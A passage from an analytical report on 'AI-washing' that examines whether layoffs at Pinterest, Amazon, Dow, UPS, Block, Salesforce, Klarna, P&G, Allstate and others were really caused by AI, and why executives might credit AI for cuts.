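The term "AI-washing" therefore only partly fits Pinterest. The company did spend more on AI, and it never claimed that software had taken over the jobs. But weak advertising sales probably mattered at least as much as AI, and the sales reorganization would have made sense without AI. In March, shareholders sued Pinterest, alleging that it had concealed the damage tariffs were doing to its advertising revenue. If a court agreed, the January filing's emphasis on AI would look more like a distraction.

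### The largest spenders

Pinterest mostly rents its computing power. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment) was only $16.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenCapital. In May it agreed to buy at least $4 billion of cloud services from Amazon over five years, or about $800 million a year. Not all of that is for AI, but some of Pinterest's AI spending goes to Amazon, which, like the other large cloud companies, uses such payments to help pay for data centers and chips.

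These companies spend on a very different scale. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs estimates AI-related capital expenditure by companies worldwide at more than $1 trillion for 2026. Annual US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1% of the country's economic output.

Layoffs can pay for only a small part of this spending. If each of the 142,393 jobs in Challenger's AI tally for January to November 2026 cost $200,000 a year, which is probably too high for many, cutting them all would save about $28 billion a year. That is about 4% of the increase in US hardware investment and less than 3% of Goldman's worldwide total. Companies would have to cut five million such jobs to save $1 trillion in a year.

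Some analysts have argued that Amazon cut staff to help fund its data centers, although Jassy denied that money was the real reason for the October round. If each job cost $200,000 a year, cutting roughly 30,000 would save $6 billion a year, less than a month of Amazon's profit at $21 billion a quarter. If Amazon accounted for just a tenth of Goldman's total, or $100 billion, the layoffs would cover 6% of one year's spending. They would cover only 12% even if the jobs cost twice as much, so Amazon can't have been relying on layoffs to pay for its data centers.

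The analysts' argument is stronger if it is about profits rather than cash. A company that builds a data center spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the buildings and equipment, a practice called depreciation, so only part of the cost is subtracted from each year's profit. If Amazon spread $100 billion evenly over six years, its annual costs would rise by about $17 billion. A $6 billion saving on payroll would offset more than a third of that.

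So layoffs too small to finance a data center can still noticeably reduce its effect on reported profits. That gives executives a reason to cut staff even when the company has enough cash and AI has not taken over any of the work. The layoffs offset a smaller share of the costs if the company keeps building, because each further $100 billion adds $17 billion to annual costs, while the original layoffs still save only $6 billion.

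## Dow, UPS and automation inside cost-cutting plans

Dow and UPS announced job cuts in the same week of January 2026 as Amazon and Pinterest, and the Associated Press' *Dow to cut about 4,500 jobs as emphasis shifts to AI* (2026) mentions all four companies. Dow, which makes chemicals and plastics, named AI as one part of a broad plan to raise profits during a long slump in its industry. UPS, the parcel carrier, was giving up deliveries that lost money. Its executives did not blame AI for the cuts, but they expected sorting machines to reduce the labor the company needed. In plans like these, AI or automation can eliminate some jobs but account for only a small part of the total cuts.

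### Dow's targets

On January 29, Dow (2026) launched Transform to Outperform, a program that would eliminate about 4,500 of its 34,600 jobs, or 13%. Dow aimed to add at least $2 billion a year to its operating earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, "in part by utilizing AI and automation." It expected about two thirds of the gain to come from productivity and one third from growth, all on top of an older $1 billion savings program.

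| Year | Earnings added that year | Running total per year | Cash cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $500 million | $500 million | $800 million to $1 billion |
| 2027 | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $300 million to $500 million |
| 2028 | $300 million | $2 billion | None |

Severance accounts for $600 million to $800 million of the cost, or about $133,000 to $178,000 per job.

The targets also give a rough idea of how much the job cuts could contribute. Two thirds of $2 billion is about $1.3 billion. If the average job cost Dow $150,000 a year, cutting 4,500 jobs would save $675 million, about half of that. The cuts could save the full $1.3 billion only if each job cost nearly $300,000. Dow was probably counting on large savings elsewhere, and AI could help with some of those without replacing any employees.

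### Dow's reasons to cut costs

Dow had a net loss of about $1.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with $35 million a year earlier, and its sales fell 9% to about $9.5 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. It had already announced about 1,500 job cuts in January 2025. That July it said it would close three European plants, which would eliminate another 800 jobs.

Dow looked for savings beyond payroll. Executives said on Dow's *FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had halved its dividend, reduced its planned investment by $1 billion, and delayed a large plant in Alberta by two years. A company taking these steps would probably be cutting jobs even if AI did not exist.

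Jim Fitterling, then chief executive, said in the January release that the program would speed up Dow's response to "the prolonged trough and structural industry challenges." A trough is the low point of the chemical industry's cycle, when producers can make more than customers want to buy and prices fall. Karen Carter, then chief operating officer, told analysts that housing and car markets were weak around the world. On the call, Fitterling named AI as one of three pressures on the company, alongside geopolitics and economic volatility.

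### What AI was supposed to do at Dow

Carter described four kinds of change. The first was a simpler operating model, under which she listed the 4,500 job cuts and a reduction in contractors. The second was new ways of working, where she expected AI to help streamline processes across the company. The other two were better service for customers and a lower cost structure, including cheaper raw materials and transport. Dow therefore tied AI more closely to its earnings target than to the job cuts. The Associated Press went further, writing that Dow, like Pinterest, was cutting jobs partly because of increased use of AI.

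Dow did not name an AI system, a task it would take over or a team that would shrink as a result, either in the release or in its executives' prepared remarks. It also did not specify which business units or sites would lose jobs, according to Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026). "AI and automation" is a broad phrase that, at a chemical company, could mean a chatbot that answers customers, office software that matches invoices to orders, or new control equipment in a plant. Chemical plants used automatic controls long before generative AI existed.

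Dow's claim could be true even though it is vague. A manufacturer with sites in 29 countries has a lot of orders, invoices and shipping documents to process, and AI can do some of that work. Simplifying at the same time also makes sense, because software can handle one standard process more easily than dozens of local ones. But Dow gave outsiders nothing they could check, such as an estimate of how many jobs it would have kept without AI.

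People who count layoffs also tend to leave out the words "in part." Dow's 4,500 would be 90% of the cuts that chemical companies had announced by the end of April 2026. Andy Challenger named AI as the primary reason those companies cited, so his firm probably put Dow's whole cut under AI. If so, Dow accounted for more than half of the roughly 7,600 cuts in January's AI tally. Dow was open about its other reasons, so it was not AI-washing in any strong sense, but a tally that allows one reason per cut would have listed AI as the only cause.

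### Dow since January

Dow had cut its senior leadership roles by about 20% by the end of the first quarter, according to Quartr's *Dow (DOW) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. The goal of a simpler organization explains these cuts better than AI does, since companies rarely replace senior executives with software.

In July Carter, by then chief executive, said the program would bring in about $200 million more in 2026 than planned, according to Reuters' *Dow beats profit estimates on higher polyethylene prices, boosts savings target* (2026). That would bring the program's total to about $700 million if the earlier target was still $500 million. Reuters gave a total of more than $1.3 billion for the year. This must include other savings, since in January Dow had expected about $1 billion from this program and the older one together.

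By then the market had also improved. The near shutdown of the Strait of Hormuz during the Middle East conflict had disrupted petrochemical supplies and pushed up the price of plastics. Dow's sales of packaging and specialty plastics rose 27% in the second quarter, and in October Dow (2026) reported that total third-quarter sales had risen 13% to $11.3 billion.

Dow did not slow the program when prices recovered, which suggests that the program was more than an emergency response to losses. But the company knew the relief might not last, because prices in the Americas had already started to fall in June. The higher savings figure covers everything in the program, including growth, so it can't be used to determine how much AI contributed.

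### The parcels UPS gave up

On January 27 UPS told investors that it expected to eliminate up to 30,000 operational jobs in 2026, mostly those of drivers and package handlers. Brian Dykes, the chief financial officer, presented the cuts as part of the last stage of a plan to deliver far fewer parcels for Amazon.

Amazon was UPS's largest customer but not a profitable one. UPS had called the business "extraordinarily dilutive" to its margins, CTV News reported, meaning that it lowered UPS's average profit per dollar of sales. According to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing*, about 60% of UPS's Amazon business lost money. The losses came from parcels shipped from Amazon's own warehouses, while returns and parcels from independent sellers on Amazon's site were profitable. In early 2025 the companies agreed to cut UPS's Amazon volume by more than half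 by June 2026.

UPS can't cut all of its costs as soon as the parcels are gone. It can schedule fewer hours almost immediately, but eliminating positions and closing buildings take longer. Dykes gave separate figures for hours, positions and buildings.

| | Result for 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon parcels per day | About 1 million fewer | 1 million fewer |
| Labor hours | 26.9 million fewer | About 25 million fewer |
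| Operational positions | 48,000 fewer | Up to 30,000 fewer |
| Buildings closed | 93 | 24 in the first half, with more under review |
| Savings | $3.5 billion | $3 billion |

UPS planned to cut the 30,000 jobs without layoffs, through attrition and a second round of buyouts for full-time drivers. The first round, in 2025, cost $175 million, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. UPS never disclosed how many drivers accepted, but FreightWaves cites an estimate of 2,000, which would mean an average of almost $90,000 each. The Teamsters, the drivers' union, opposed the offer as too low.

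Amazon was one reason UPS needed fewer drivers. Another was that UPS had begun handing some of its economy parcels to the US Postal Service for the last part of the trip. Dykes said the buyouts could reflect those lost stops as well. That work still exists, but the Postal Service does it.

### What 30,000 positions amount to

Spread over 30,000 positions, 25 million hours is about 830 hours per position. That is about 16 hours a week, or 40% of a full-time year of 2,080 hours (40 hours a week). The 25 million hours equal the work of about 12,000 full-time employees.

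The most likely explanation is that many of the positions were part-time. Dykes told Reuters that much of the reduction would come from not replacing part-time workers who left, according to CTV News. Sorting suits part-time shifts because parcels arrive in waves and have to leave within a few hours.

Timing could also explain some of the gap, because a position that UPS eliminates in July saves only half a year of hours in 2026. If the positions disappeared at a steady rate through the year, each would be gone for six months on average, and 830 hours over six months is about 32 hours a week. UPS also reports hours and positions separately, so they may not match exactly. The true average is probably between 16 and 32 hours a week, which is still less than full-time.

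The number of positions therefore overstates the loss of work. It also doesn't show how many people lost a job against their will, and under UPS's plan nobody would. The loss mainly affects people who would otherwise have been hired later and who can't know that they were affected.

### Sorting machines and generative AI

UPS expected technology to save labor and was much more specific than Dow about how. Carol Tomé, the chief executive, said UPS had 127 automated buildings and would add 24 in 2026. Handling a parcel in an automated building cost 28% less than in a conventional one. Nando Cesarone, another executive, said UPS was closing older, labor-intensive sites and moving their parcels to automated ones.

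This plan predated the withdrawal from Amazon. Dykes said that when UPS signed its 2023 contract with the Teamsters, which raised wages sharply, it already intended to invest in a network that needed less labor. So automation itself caused some of the cuts, and fewer parcels made it easier to close the old buildings.

Automation probably had only a small direct effect on UPS's costs in 2026. The company expected the share of its US parcels handled in automated buildings to rise from 66.5% to 68% over the year. If a conventional building handles a parcel for $1 and an automated one for 72 cents, that shift lowers the average cost from 81.4 cents to 81 cents, or by about half a percent. This estimate leaves out savings still to come from the 57 buildings that UPS automated in 2025. On the other hand, automated buildings may also be newer and busier, in which case automation would explain only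 part of the 28% cost difference.

The machines also use a different technology from what most people now mean by AI. In an automated sorting center, scanners read the label on each parcel and conveyors send it toward the right truck. The system follows rules set by engineers, and carriers used similar equipment for decades before ChatGPT appeared, although some newer warehouse robots use machine learning to recognize and grip objects. Generative AI mainly affects office work, and replacing package handlers with conveyors is not evidence that a chatbot can do an accountant's job.

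Sorting equipment and AI software also spread at different speeds. A company has to install sorting equipment one building at a time, which is partly why UPS expected to gain only 1.5 percentage points in a year. It can give an AI system to every office employee within weeks, although reorganizing the work around it takes longer. Anyone who counts both as "AI" will have trouble predicting which jobs are at risk and how soon.

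On the January call, UPS executives mentioned AI only when discussing customs paperwork. Tomé said that AI and the company's newer customs systems had helped it process nearly 90% of cross-border transactions digitally. The number of US customs entries UPS handled daily had more than quadrupled in a year. AI may well have saved UPS from hiring more customs staff, but a count of job cuts would not include avoided hires, and the 30,000 positions were in a different part of the company.

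UPS executives tied those positions to lower volume, so the link to AI came largely from news coverage. Some coverage implied the link only by mentioning UPS alongside companies that had cited AI, as the Associated Press did in its story on Dow. The trade press was more careful, with Supply Chain Dive and FreightWaves both attributing the cuts to the loss of Amazon parcels. The Challenger report seems to have done the same, since it listed lost contracts among the main reasons for January's cuts, although UPS had chosen to give up this business.

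### The 48,000 positions cut in 2025

Reports disagree about who held the 48,000 positions that UPS cut in 2025, because the company reached that number in two different ways. In October 2025, UPS said it had cut about 34,000 operational positions in nine months, a figure Newsday traces to a regulatory filing. According to AM 590 The Answer's *UPS cuts 48,000 jobs in the year to date*, UPS also announced about 14,000 cuts, mostly in management, bringing the total to 48,000.

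In January, Dykes said UPS had cut 48,000 operational positions, a figure that included 15,000 fewer seasonal positions than in 2024. The other 33,000 are close to the 34,000 in October's filing, which Bloomberg's *UPS Jumps After Sweeping Job Cuts Push Profit Above Estimates* (2025) described as permanent jobs. The full-year total he gave in January therefore appears to exclude the management cuts. If so, UPS eliminated about 48,000 permanent positions in operations and management and also hired 15,000 fewer people for the holidays.

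If generative AI replaced anyone's work at UPS, it was more likely in the 14,000 mostly managerial jobs than in those of drivers and package handlers. But the January plan that drew much attention covered only operational jobs. In early 2024, the company had made conflicting statements about whether AI played a part in its layoffs.

### UPS by late 2026

By October UPS had completed much of its overhaul, and its core business was growing again. In Estrada's *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter* (2026), Dykes said that parcel volume from small and midsize US businesses had risen 3.7% in the third quarter. Total revenue rose 6.7%. UPS also raised its forecasts for the year, which Reuters' *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026) attributed partly to fewer low-margin deliveries for Amazon.

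UPS had about 460,000 employees, according to *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue* (Yamanouchi, 2026), compared with about 490,000 in 2024. The drop is smaller than the announced cuts might suggest, but the comparison is loose because UPS also bought other businesses during that time and the newer figure may be several months old.

Tomé said that UPS was entering the holidays with its "most automated and efficient network" ever. But its US business handled 3.3% fewer parcels a day than a year earlier, and its adjusted cost per parcel rose 5.5%, according to *United Parcel Service (UPS) Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pham, 2026). The higher cost doesn't mean that automation failed to save money, because UPS had deliberately shifted toward heavier parcels and longer distances, which cost more to carry. Customers were also paying 6.1% more per parcel.

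UPS still planned to hire 100,000 seasonal workers in the United States to help with an extra 4 million parcels a day, or 40 parcels per worker. At that rate, losing a million Amazon parcels a day would eliminate the need for about 25,000 workers, most of the 30,000 positions in the January plan. The real number could be higher, because regular employees also handle some of the extra holiday parcels, leaving fewer than 40 per seasonal worker. The loss of Amazon's business could therefore explain nearly all of the planned cuts, though the estimate is too rough to rule out automation as the cause of a few thousand.

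## Companies that said AI was already doing the work

Some employers went further than Amazon, Pinterest, Dow or UPS and said that AI was already doing enough work for them to manage with far fewer people. This claim is easier to check than a forecast, because an outsider can ask which tasks the company handed over, which system now does them, how the quantity and quality of the work changed, and whether the company later hired people to do the same work. Kelsey Szamet, an employment lawyer in Los Angeles, similarly said in LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026) that a company citing AI for layoffs should be able to point to concrete changes AI has made to its organization.

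### Block

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced on February 26, 2026, that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees, leaving just under 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," its founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote in a letter to shareholders (Kurtenbach, 2026). He said the business was strong and, according to LeadDev, told Wired that sharp recent advances in AI tools had prompted the decision. Block's shares jumped more than 20% (Kurtenbach, 2026).

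Block can name a specific system, Goose, which it began developing in early 2024 to let general-purpose AI models carry out work using a company's own tools. It is harder to tell which of the 4,000 people's tasks Goose took over. Dorsey credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams," and a flatter organization needs fewer managers whether or not it uses AI. According to Fortune (2026), Block's leaders also chose a single "bold, decisive" restructuring to match where they believed the world was heading. That makes some of the 4,000 cuts anticipatory layoffs, even though Dorsey presented them as a response to what AI could already do.

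Critics said Block was cutting jobs because it had hired too many people during the pandemic. The company's recent history gives this explanation some support. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs in several rounds, often after annual performance reviews, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). It was also trying to integrate Square and Cash App, which could make some jobs redundant even without AI.

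Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, rejected the criticism. "I don't think this is about bloat," she told Fortune. She pointed to Block's gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services) per employee. This was about $500,000 in 2019 and barely changed as the workforce grew, according to *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'* (Estrada, 2026). It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million for 2026.

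Block's gross profit grew about as fast as its workforce in the flat years, which is a fair reply to the charge of overhiring. But a software company usually hopes to earn more per employee as it gets bigger, so a critic could read the same figures as evidence of waste. The increase in 2024 is also hard to attribute to AI, because Block had only just started building Goose that year and was already reorganizing and trimming staff.

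Outsiders can learn very little about AI from the $2 million target. Cutting staff from 10,000 to 6,000 raises gross profit per employee by two thirds even if nothing else changes. With the 19% growth in gross profit that Block later forecast for 2026, the increase is 98%. Any company that cut the same share of its staff and kept growing at that rate would therefore see the same doubling.

More importantly, Block's growth continued in the first months after the layoffs. In its May letter to shareholders, Block (2026) reported that it had beaten its forecasts, and it raised its outlook for the year. It expected adjusted earnings per share to grow 62%, much faster than gross profit, which is consistent with lower payroll costs. These results suggest that the 4,000 people weren't essential to the business in the short run, but they can't show whether AI replaced them or Block hadn't needed them.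 A payments company can also keep collecting fees long after it stops building new products.

Block's figures on software development are better evidence for Dorsey. By mid-April, production code changes per engineer were more than 2.5 times their January level. The layoffs could explain part of the increase, if the engineers who stayed were the most productive or took over their former colleagues' work. But if Block cut its engineers by 40%, like the rest of its staff, the total number of changes grew by about half, and taking over colleagues' work would not have raised the total.

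It could still overstate the gain, since AI tools make it easy to produce many small changes, and code is only one part of running a company. Vinny Costa, a software engineer who had worked at a large gaming company, told LeadDev that faster coding there had given product managers and business analysts more decisions to make and more meetings to attend. Block cut jobs well beyond engineering but has not published comparable figures for its other departments.

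Several former employees told The Guardian that the tools could not do what Dorsey believed they could. They knew the work but also had reason to be angry. Within weeks, at least four people, about 0.1% of those laid off, said Block had rehired them. That is too few to count as a reversal, but it suggests that Block made some of its choices in a hurry. Fortune (2026) reported that Block also laid off a woman who had joined only weeks earlier to build AI.

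### Salesforce and Atlassian

Salesforce, which sells business software, made a narrower claim that is easier to test. In a podcast interview released around the start of September 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the customer support staff from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads." The company was using Agentforce, its own line of AI agents, to answer customers' questions. Benioff said the agents had handled about 1.5 million conversations, roughly as many as his human staff, with similar satisfaction scores.

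If software handles half the conversations, a support team that is 44% smaller is about what one would expect. The numbers fit less well if the software mostly answered easy questions, such as how to reset a password, and left people the problems that take hours, because each conversation counts the same however long it takes.

The figure of 4,000 also includes transfers and attrition, so it isn't a count of layoffs. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support employees into sales, professional services and other work, and that it no longer needed to refill support engineer jobs because the number of cases had fallen. Benioff also had a commercial interest in the story, because a support department that runs on Agentforce helps advertise it. Even so, Salesforce named the task, the system and the amount of work, while Block did that only for its engineers.

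Atlassian, the Australian company behind the project-tracking software Jira, is a weaker example. In March 2026 it cut about 1,600 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, gave an explanation closer to Pinterest's than to Dorsey's. He said the savings would help pay for investment in AI and in sales to large companies. He acknowledged that AI was also changing how many people Atlassian needed in some areas, but he did not say it had taken over the 1,600 jobs.

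LeadDev mentions Atlassian among the suspected cases of AI-washing and notes that shares in both Atlassian and Block had fallen steeply before the cuts. A falling share price gives executives a reason to reduce costs. In Atlassian's case, however, the fall is hard to separate fully from AI, because investors had been selling shares in software companies partly out of fear that AI would take their customers.

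Michael O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told LeadDev that many of the cuts technology companies blamed on AI could really be about profits. He compared workers' skills with the abilities of recent AI models and found that computing jobs made up only a small share of those AI was likely to eliminate. Jobs in office administration, sales and finance were at greater risk. But his model estimates what AI could do across whole occupations, so it can't be used to determine what happened at one company. If Block's code figures are even roughly right, some software teams have changed faster than he expected.

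### Cuts that employers reversed

Klarna, a payments company, published more about its AI system than almost any other employer, and is also the best-known case of a company changing its mind. In February 2024, soon after its hiring freeze, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. The average time to resolve a request had fallen from 11 minutes to under 2, and repeat inquiries were down 25%.

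These are the right kinds of measures, but a short conversation looks efficient in the data even if it ended because the customer gave up. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, starting with a pilot for remote workers on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a human.

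Klarna reversed its policy of relying on AI as far as possible, but it kept most of the reduction in its workforce, so the common description of its experiment as a failure goes too far. In November 2025 the company said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the reversal. Klarna's own workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 2,900, mostly through attrition. Neither number includes its many customer service agents who worked for outside contractors.

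In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21 the bank reversed all the cuts, apologized, acknowledged that it still needed the jobs, and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay.

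The bank's own figures should have raised doubts from the start. Two thousand calls a week spread over 45 people is about 44 each, or nine a day. At ten minutes a call, nine calls would take an hour and a half. Unless the calls were unusually long, the bot had saved the work of perhaps ten people.

Outsiders learned about the mistake because a union had members answering the phones and could contest the bank's account before a tribunal. Most American office workers have neither a union nor such a tribunal, so an employer that makes the same error in the United States can advertise the jobs again a few months later without explaining why.

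That makes it hard to know how common reversals are, and the published estimates come from firms that sell advice or software to employers. According to LeadDev, Forrester predicted in its 2026 future-of-work report that companies would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Gartner, another research and advisory firm, predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire for similar work under different job titles by 2027. These forecasts don't show that reversals on this scale have happened.

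The most widely quoted survey is from 2025. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, paid for the research and surveyed more than 1,000 senior managers. Of those, 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. A wrong decision could mean cutting the wrong people as well as cutting too many, and a manager who regrets a layoff may never reverse it. Orgvue also benefits if employers believe they plan their workforces badly.

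### Procter & Gamble

Procter & Gamble (P&G) planned the largest job cut of the employers outside the technology industry that cited AI in November 2026. Luc Reynaert, its chief product supply officer, told investors on November 19 that the cut of 20% to 30% in product-supply staff by 2030 would include contractors.

P&G did not say how many jobs it would cut. It had earlier said that 52,000 people in 35 countries worked in the affected areas, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). That would mean 10,400 to 15,600 cuts before counting contractors. The jump in Ohio's November count, about 14,400 cuts, falls within that range. If P&G accounts for most of the jump, the Challenger report's American total includes thousands of jobs in other countries.

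P&G has described the work it wants to automate only in general terms. It is building what it calls an "intelligent, self-orchestrating Product Supply network" to detect changes in demand and adjust supply to match, according to *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026). Processes that several people used to handle will run automatically. That sounds more like planning and scheduling than running production machinery, but the target covers the whole department. Sellers notes that P&G has not said which plants, countries or types of job are involved.

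Much of the plan is also older than the current enthusiasm for AI agents. P&G has worked for several years on its Supply 3.0 program, which combines automation with staff training and a steadier supply of goods, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). In June 2025 P&G used similar language about "digitization and automation" when it announced up to 7,000 non-manufacturing job cuts. Human Resources Director reports that the company named AI among its reasons for the 2030 target. As at UPS, though, "automation" can include equipment that has little to do with generative AI.

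Costs are the other obvious motive. P&G expects higher commodity prices to cut its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2027. Its supply plan should save $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, partly through the job cuts. Brian Jacobsen, chief economic strategist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of P&G's broader savings target was real efficiency and how much would only offset energy and freight costs. P&G's finance chief, Andre Schulten, said the main aim was to reinvest the savings in faster growth.

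The slow timetable makes it more believable that the planned cuts are due to automation. P&G would have to lose about 5% to 9% of the remaining workforce each year to shrink it by 20% to 30% in four years. It could do much of that through attrition and wait until each plant's new systems work before reducing the staff there, though it hasn't promised to do either.

### Allstate

Allstate, the Illinois insurer, has described its AI systems more clearly than the jobs they affect. It cited AI as a factor in its job cuts, according to Human Resources Director, and CFi.CN describes an AI efficiency program that includes plans to reduce staff. Announced job cuts in November were about 5,100 higher than a year earlier in both Illinois and the insurance industry, according to Blumenfeld. Cuts at one large Illinois insurer could explain both increases, and Allstate is the obvious candidate, but other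 big insurers are also based in the state.

Allstate introduced its main system, ALLIE (Allstate's Large Language Intelligent Ecosystem), in August 2026. The company has also launched Ask Allstate, an AI agent that answers customers' questions, and plans to release a personal assistant for customers early in 2027, according to *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026). Allstate was still testing the assistant's algorithms in early November. Tom Wilson, the chief executive, presented the assistant to analysts mainly as a way to win customers who would rather deal with a machine.

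The service calls are the most promising evidence of replacement. Allstate had expanded ALLIE to handle "millions of service calls," Wilson said in remarks quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). That could be a large amount of work, but "handle" could mean that ALLIE resolved the call, or that it took down a policy number and passed the caller to a person, and the two have very different effects on staffing. Allstate's quarterly profit had also just fallen about 45% because of catastrophe claims. One bad season is a poor reason for a permanent reorganization, but it can make executives more willing to approve one.

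### Telling replacement from relabeling

Outsiders would need several kinds of evidence to judge claims like these, because almost any single fact is consistent with more than one explanation.

| Evidence | If AI replaced the work | If the company relabeled an ordinary cut |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The system does the work before the jobs go | The jobs go first, often in every department on one day |
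| Jobs cut | Mostly those whose tasks the system does | Spread widely, or concentrated in weak businesses |
| Amount of work | Steady or growing with fewer people | Falls, or moves to contractors and remaining staff |
| Quality | Errors, complaints and repeat requests stay level | They rise after the cuts |
| Later hiring | Few openings for the same work | The work returns under new job titles or in other countries |

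Overstaffing is the hardest explanation to rule out. An overstaffed company can lay people off and produce as much as before, with no loss of quality and no rehiring. That would look like AI successfully replacing workers in three of the table's five rows. To tell the difference, an outsider would need records from the AI system, such as the share of customer requests it closed without human help and how many of those customers came back with the same problem. Employers already collect this information to decide whether the software is worth paying for.

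Comparing teams would help even more. Block cut nearly half its staff at once, which left few unaffected teams to compare with the rest. P&G will probably automate its plants at different times between now and 2030. If it reported each plant's output per hour of labor and the date its new systems started working, outsiders could check whether staffing fell first at the automated plants or at the same rate everywhere.

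## Why a company might prefer to blame AI

Investors usually can't tell from outside a company whether AI has replaced anyone's work. They have to judge the health of the business from the number of jobs it cuts and what its executives say about the cuts. Admitting to weak demand or overhiring gives investors a reason to think less of the company's prospects or its managers. An employer with either problem can gain by crediting AI instead, which may give investors a reason to think more of both.

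Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, considers AI an investor-friendly explanation for layoffs, according to the technology news site The Biggish. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, has argued that companies credit AI because they think investors want to hear it. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics said many layoff announcements that credited AI looked like "dressing up layoffs as good news rather than bad," as quoted by the blog Intelligibberish (2026).

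### Why the excuse can work on skeptical investors

Suppose a company's shares are worth $110 if AI has made it more efficient, and $90 if it is cutting jobs because customers are leaving. If investors believe whatever executives tell them, a struggling company gains $20 a share by attributing the job cuts to AI.

Now suppose investors know that half the companies crediting AI are really struggling, but can't tell which ones. They will pay about $100 for any of them. A struggling company still gains $10, while an honest one loses $10 because of the struggling companies' claims. Struggling companies benefit from blaming AI until investors almost entirely stop believing the excuse. A falling share price doesn't prove the excuse failed, because the price might have fallen further if the company had admitted the real problem.

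Blaming AI hides some problems better than others. A listed company has to publish its sales every quarter, so it can't hide weak demand for long by talking about AI. Dow mentioned AI on the same day it reported a quarterly loss of $1.5 billion. Overhiring is easier to hide, because the accounts don't show how many employees have too little to do.

The excuse also has to be believable. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* describes AI systems that can transcribe meetings, write code and automate some office processes but are far from replacing whole departments. AI agents have since become much more capable, which makes companies' claims more likely to be true but also makes false claims harder to spot.

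### Tariffs and the White House

Peter Cohan, who teaches strategy at Babson College, has suggested that companies may blame AI for layoffs to avoid blaming tariffs. Tariffs are one of President Trump's main policies, and a company that publicly blamed them for layoffs would risk angering the administration.

The White House had already criticized Amazon after the news site Punchbowl News reported on April 29, 2025, that the company planned to show shoppers how much tariffs added to the price of each product. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called this a "hostile and political act." Amazon said the same day that the team running Haul, its low-cost store, had considered the idea, but that the company had never approved it and would not go ahead.

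The episode makes Cohan's argument plausible, since other executives could see how quickly the White House would attack a large company over tariffs. But the dispute was about prices on a shopping site, and it doesn't show that any company changed its explanation for a layoff. Some companies have also talked about tariffs when explaining poor results, as Pinterest did less than three months before it announced its layoffs.

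Employers blamed only 7,908 job cuts on tariffs in 2025, according to the Challenger report, but that doesn't settle the question either. Employers may have avoided mentioning tariffs, or tariffs may have raised costs without leading directly to many layoffs. Fear of the White House explains why a company would avoid mentioning tariffs, but not why it would blame AI instead of "restructuring," which is inoffensive and doesn't invite questions about what the company's software can do.

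### Pressure to show a return on AI

Executives who have spent heavily on AI need to show results. Danni Hewson of the investment firm AJ Bell, quoted in Singh (2026), *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to prioritize AI push, shares sink*, told Reuters that many companies have to convince investors that their AI spending is worthwhile and that they are saving money elsewhere to pay for it. New products may take years to pay off and productivity gains are hard to measure, but a smaller payroll appears in the accounts within a few months.

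*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes the same pressure. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Both kinds of announcement increased together, and some companies cut jobs first to free up money for the investment. Ma concludes that managers treat layoffs as part of their AI strategy. His reading is reasonable, but both could also have increased for a separate reason, such as investors demanding higher profits from technology companies.

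This pressure can lead to real cuts as well as misleading explanations. If a chief executive lays people off to prove that an AI investment was worthwhile, AI did in a sense cause the layoffs, even if it can't do the work of the people who lost their jobs. It is still "AI-washing" if the executive then tells investors that AI can do that work.

Prestige may matter too. Geoff Colvin, a Fortune writer quoted in Clifford (2025), *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, said that having fewer employees was becoming a "badge of honor" among the heads of large companies. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, two executives told Reuters that companies already planning layoffs would use AI as an excuse, according to Singh.

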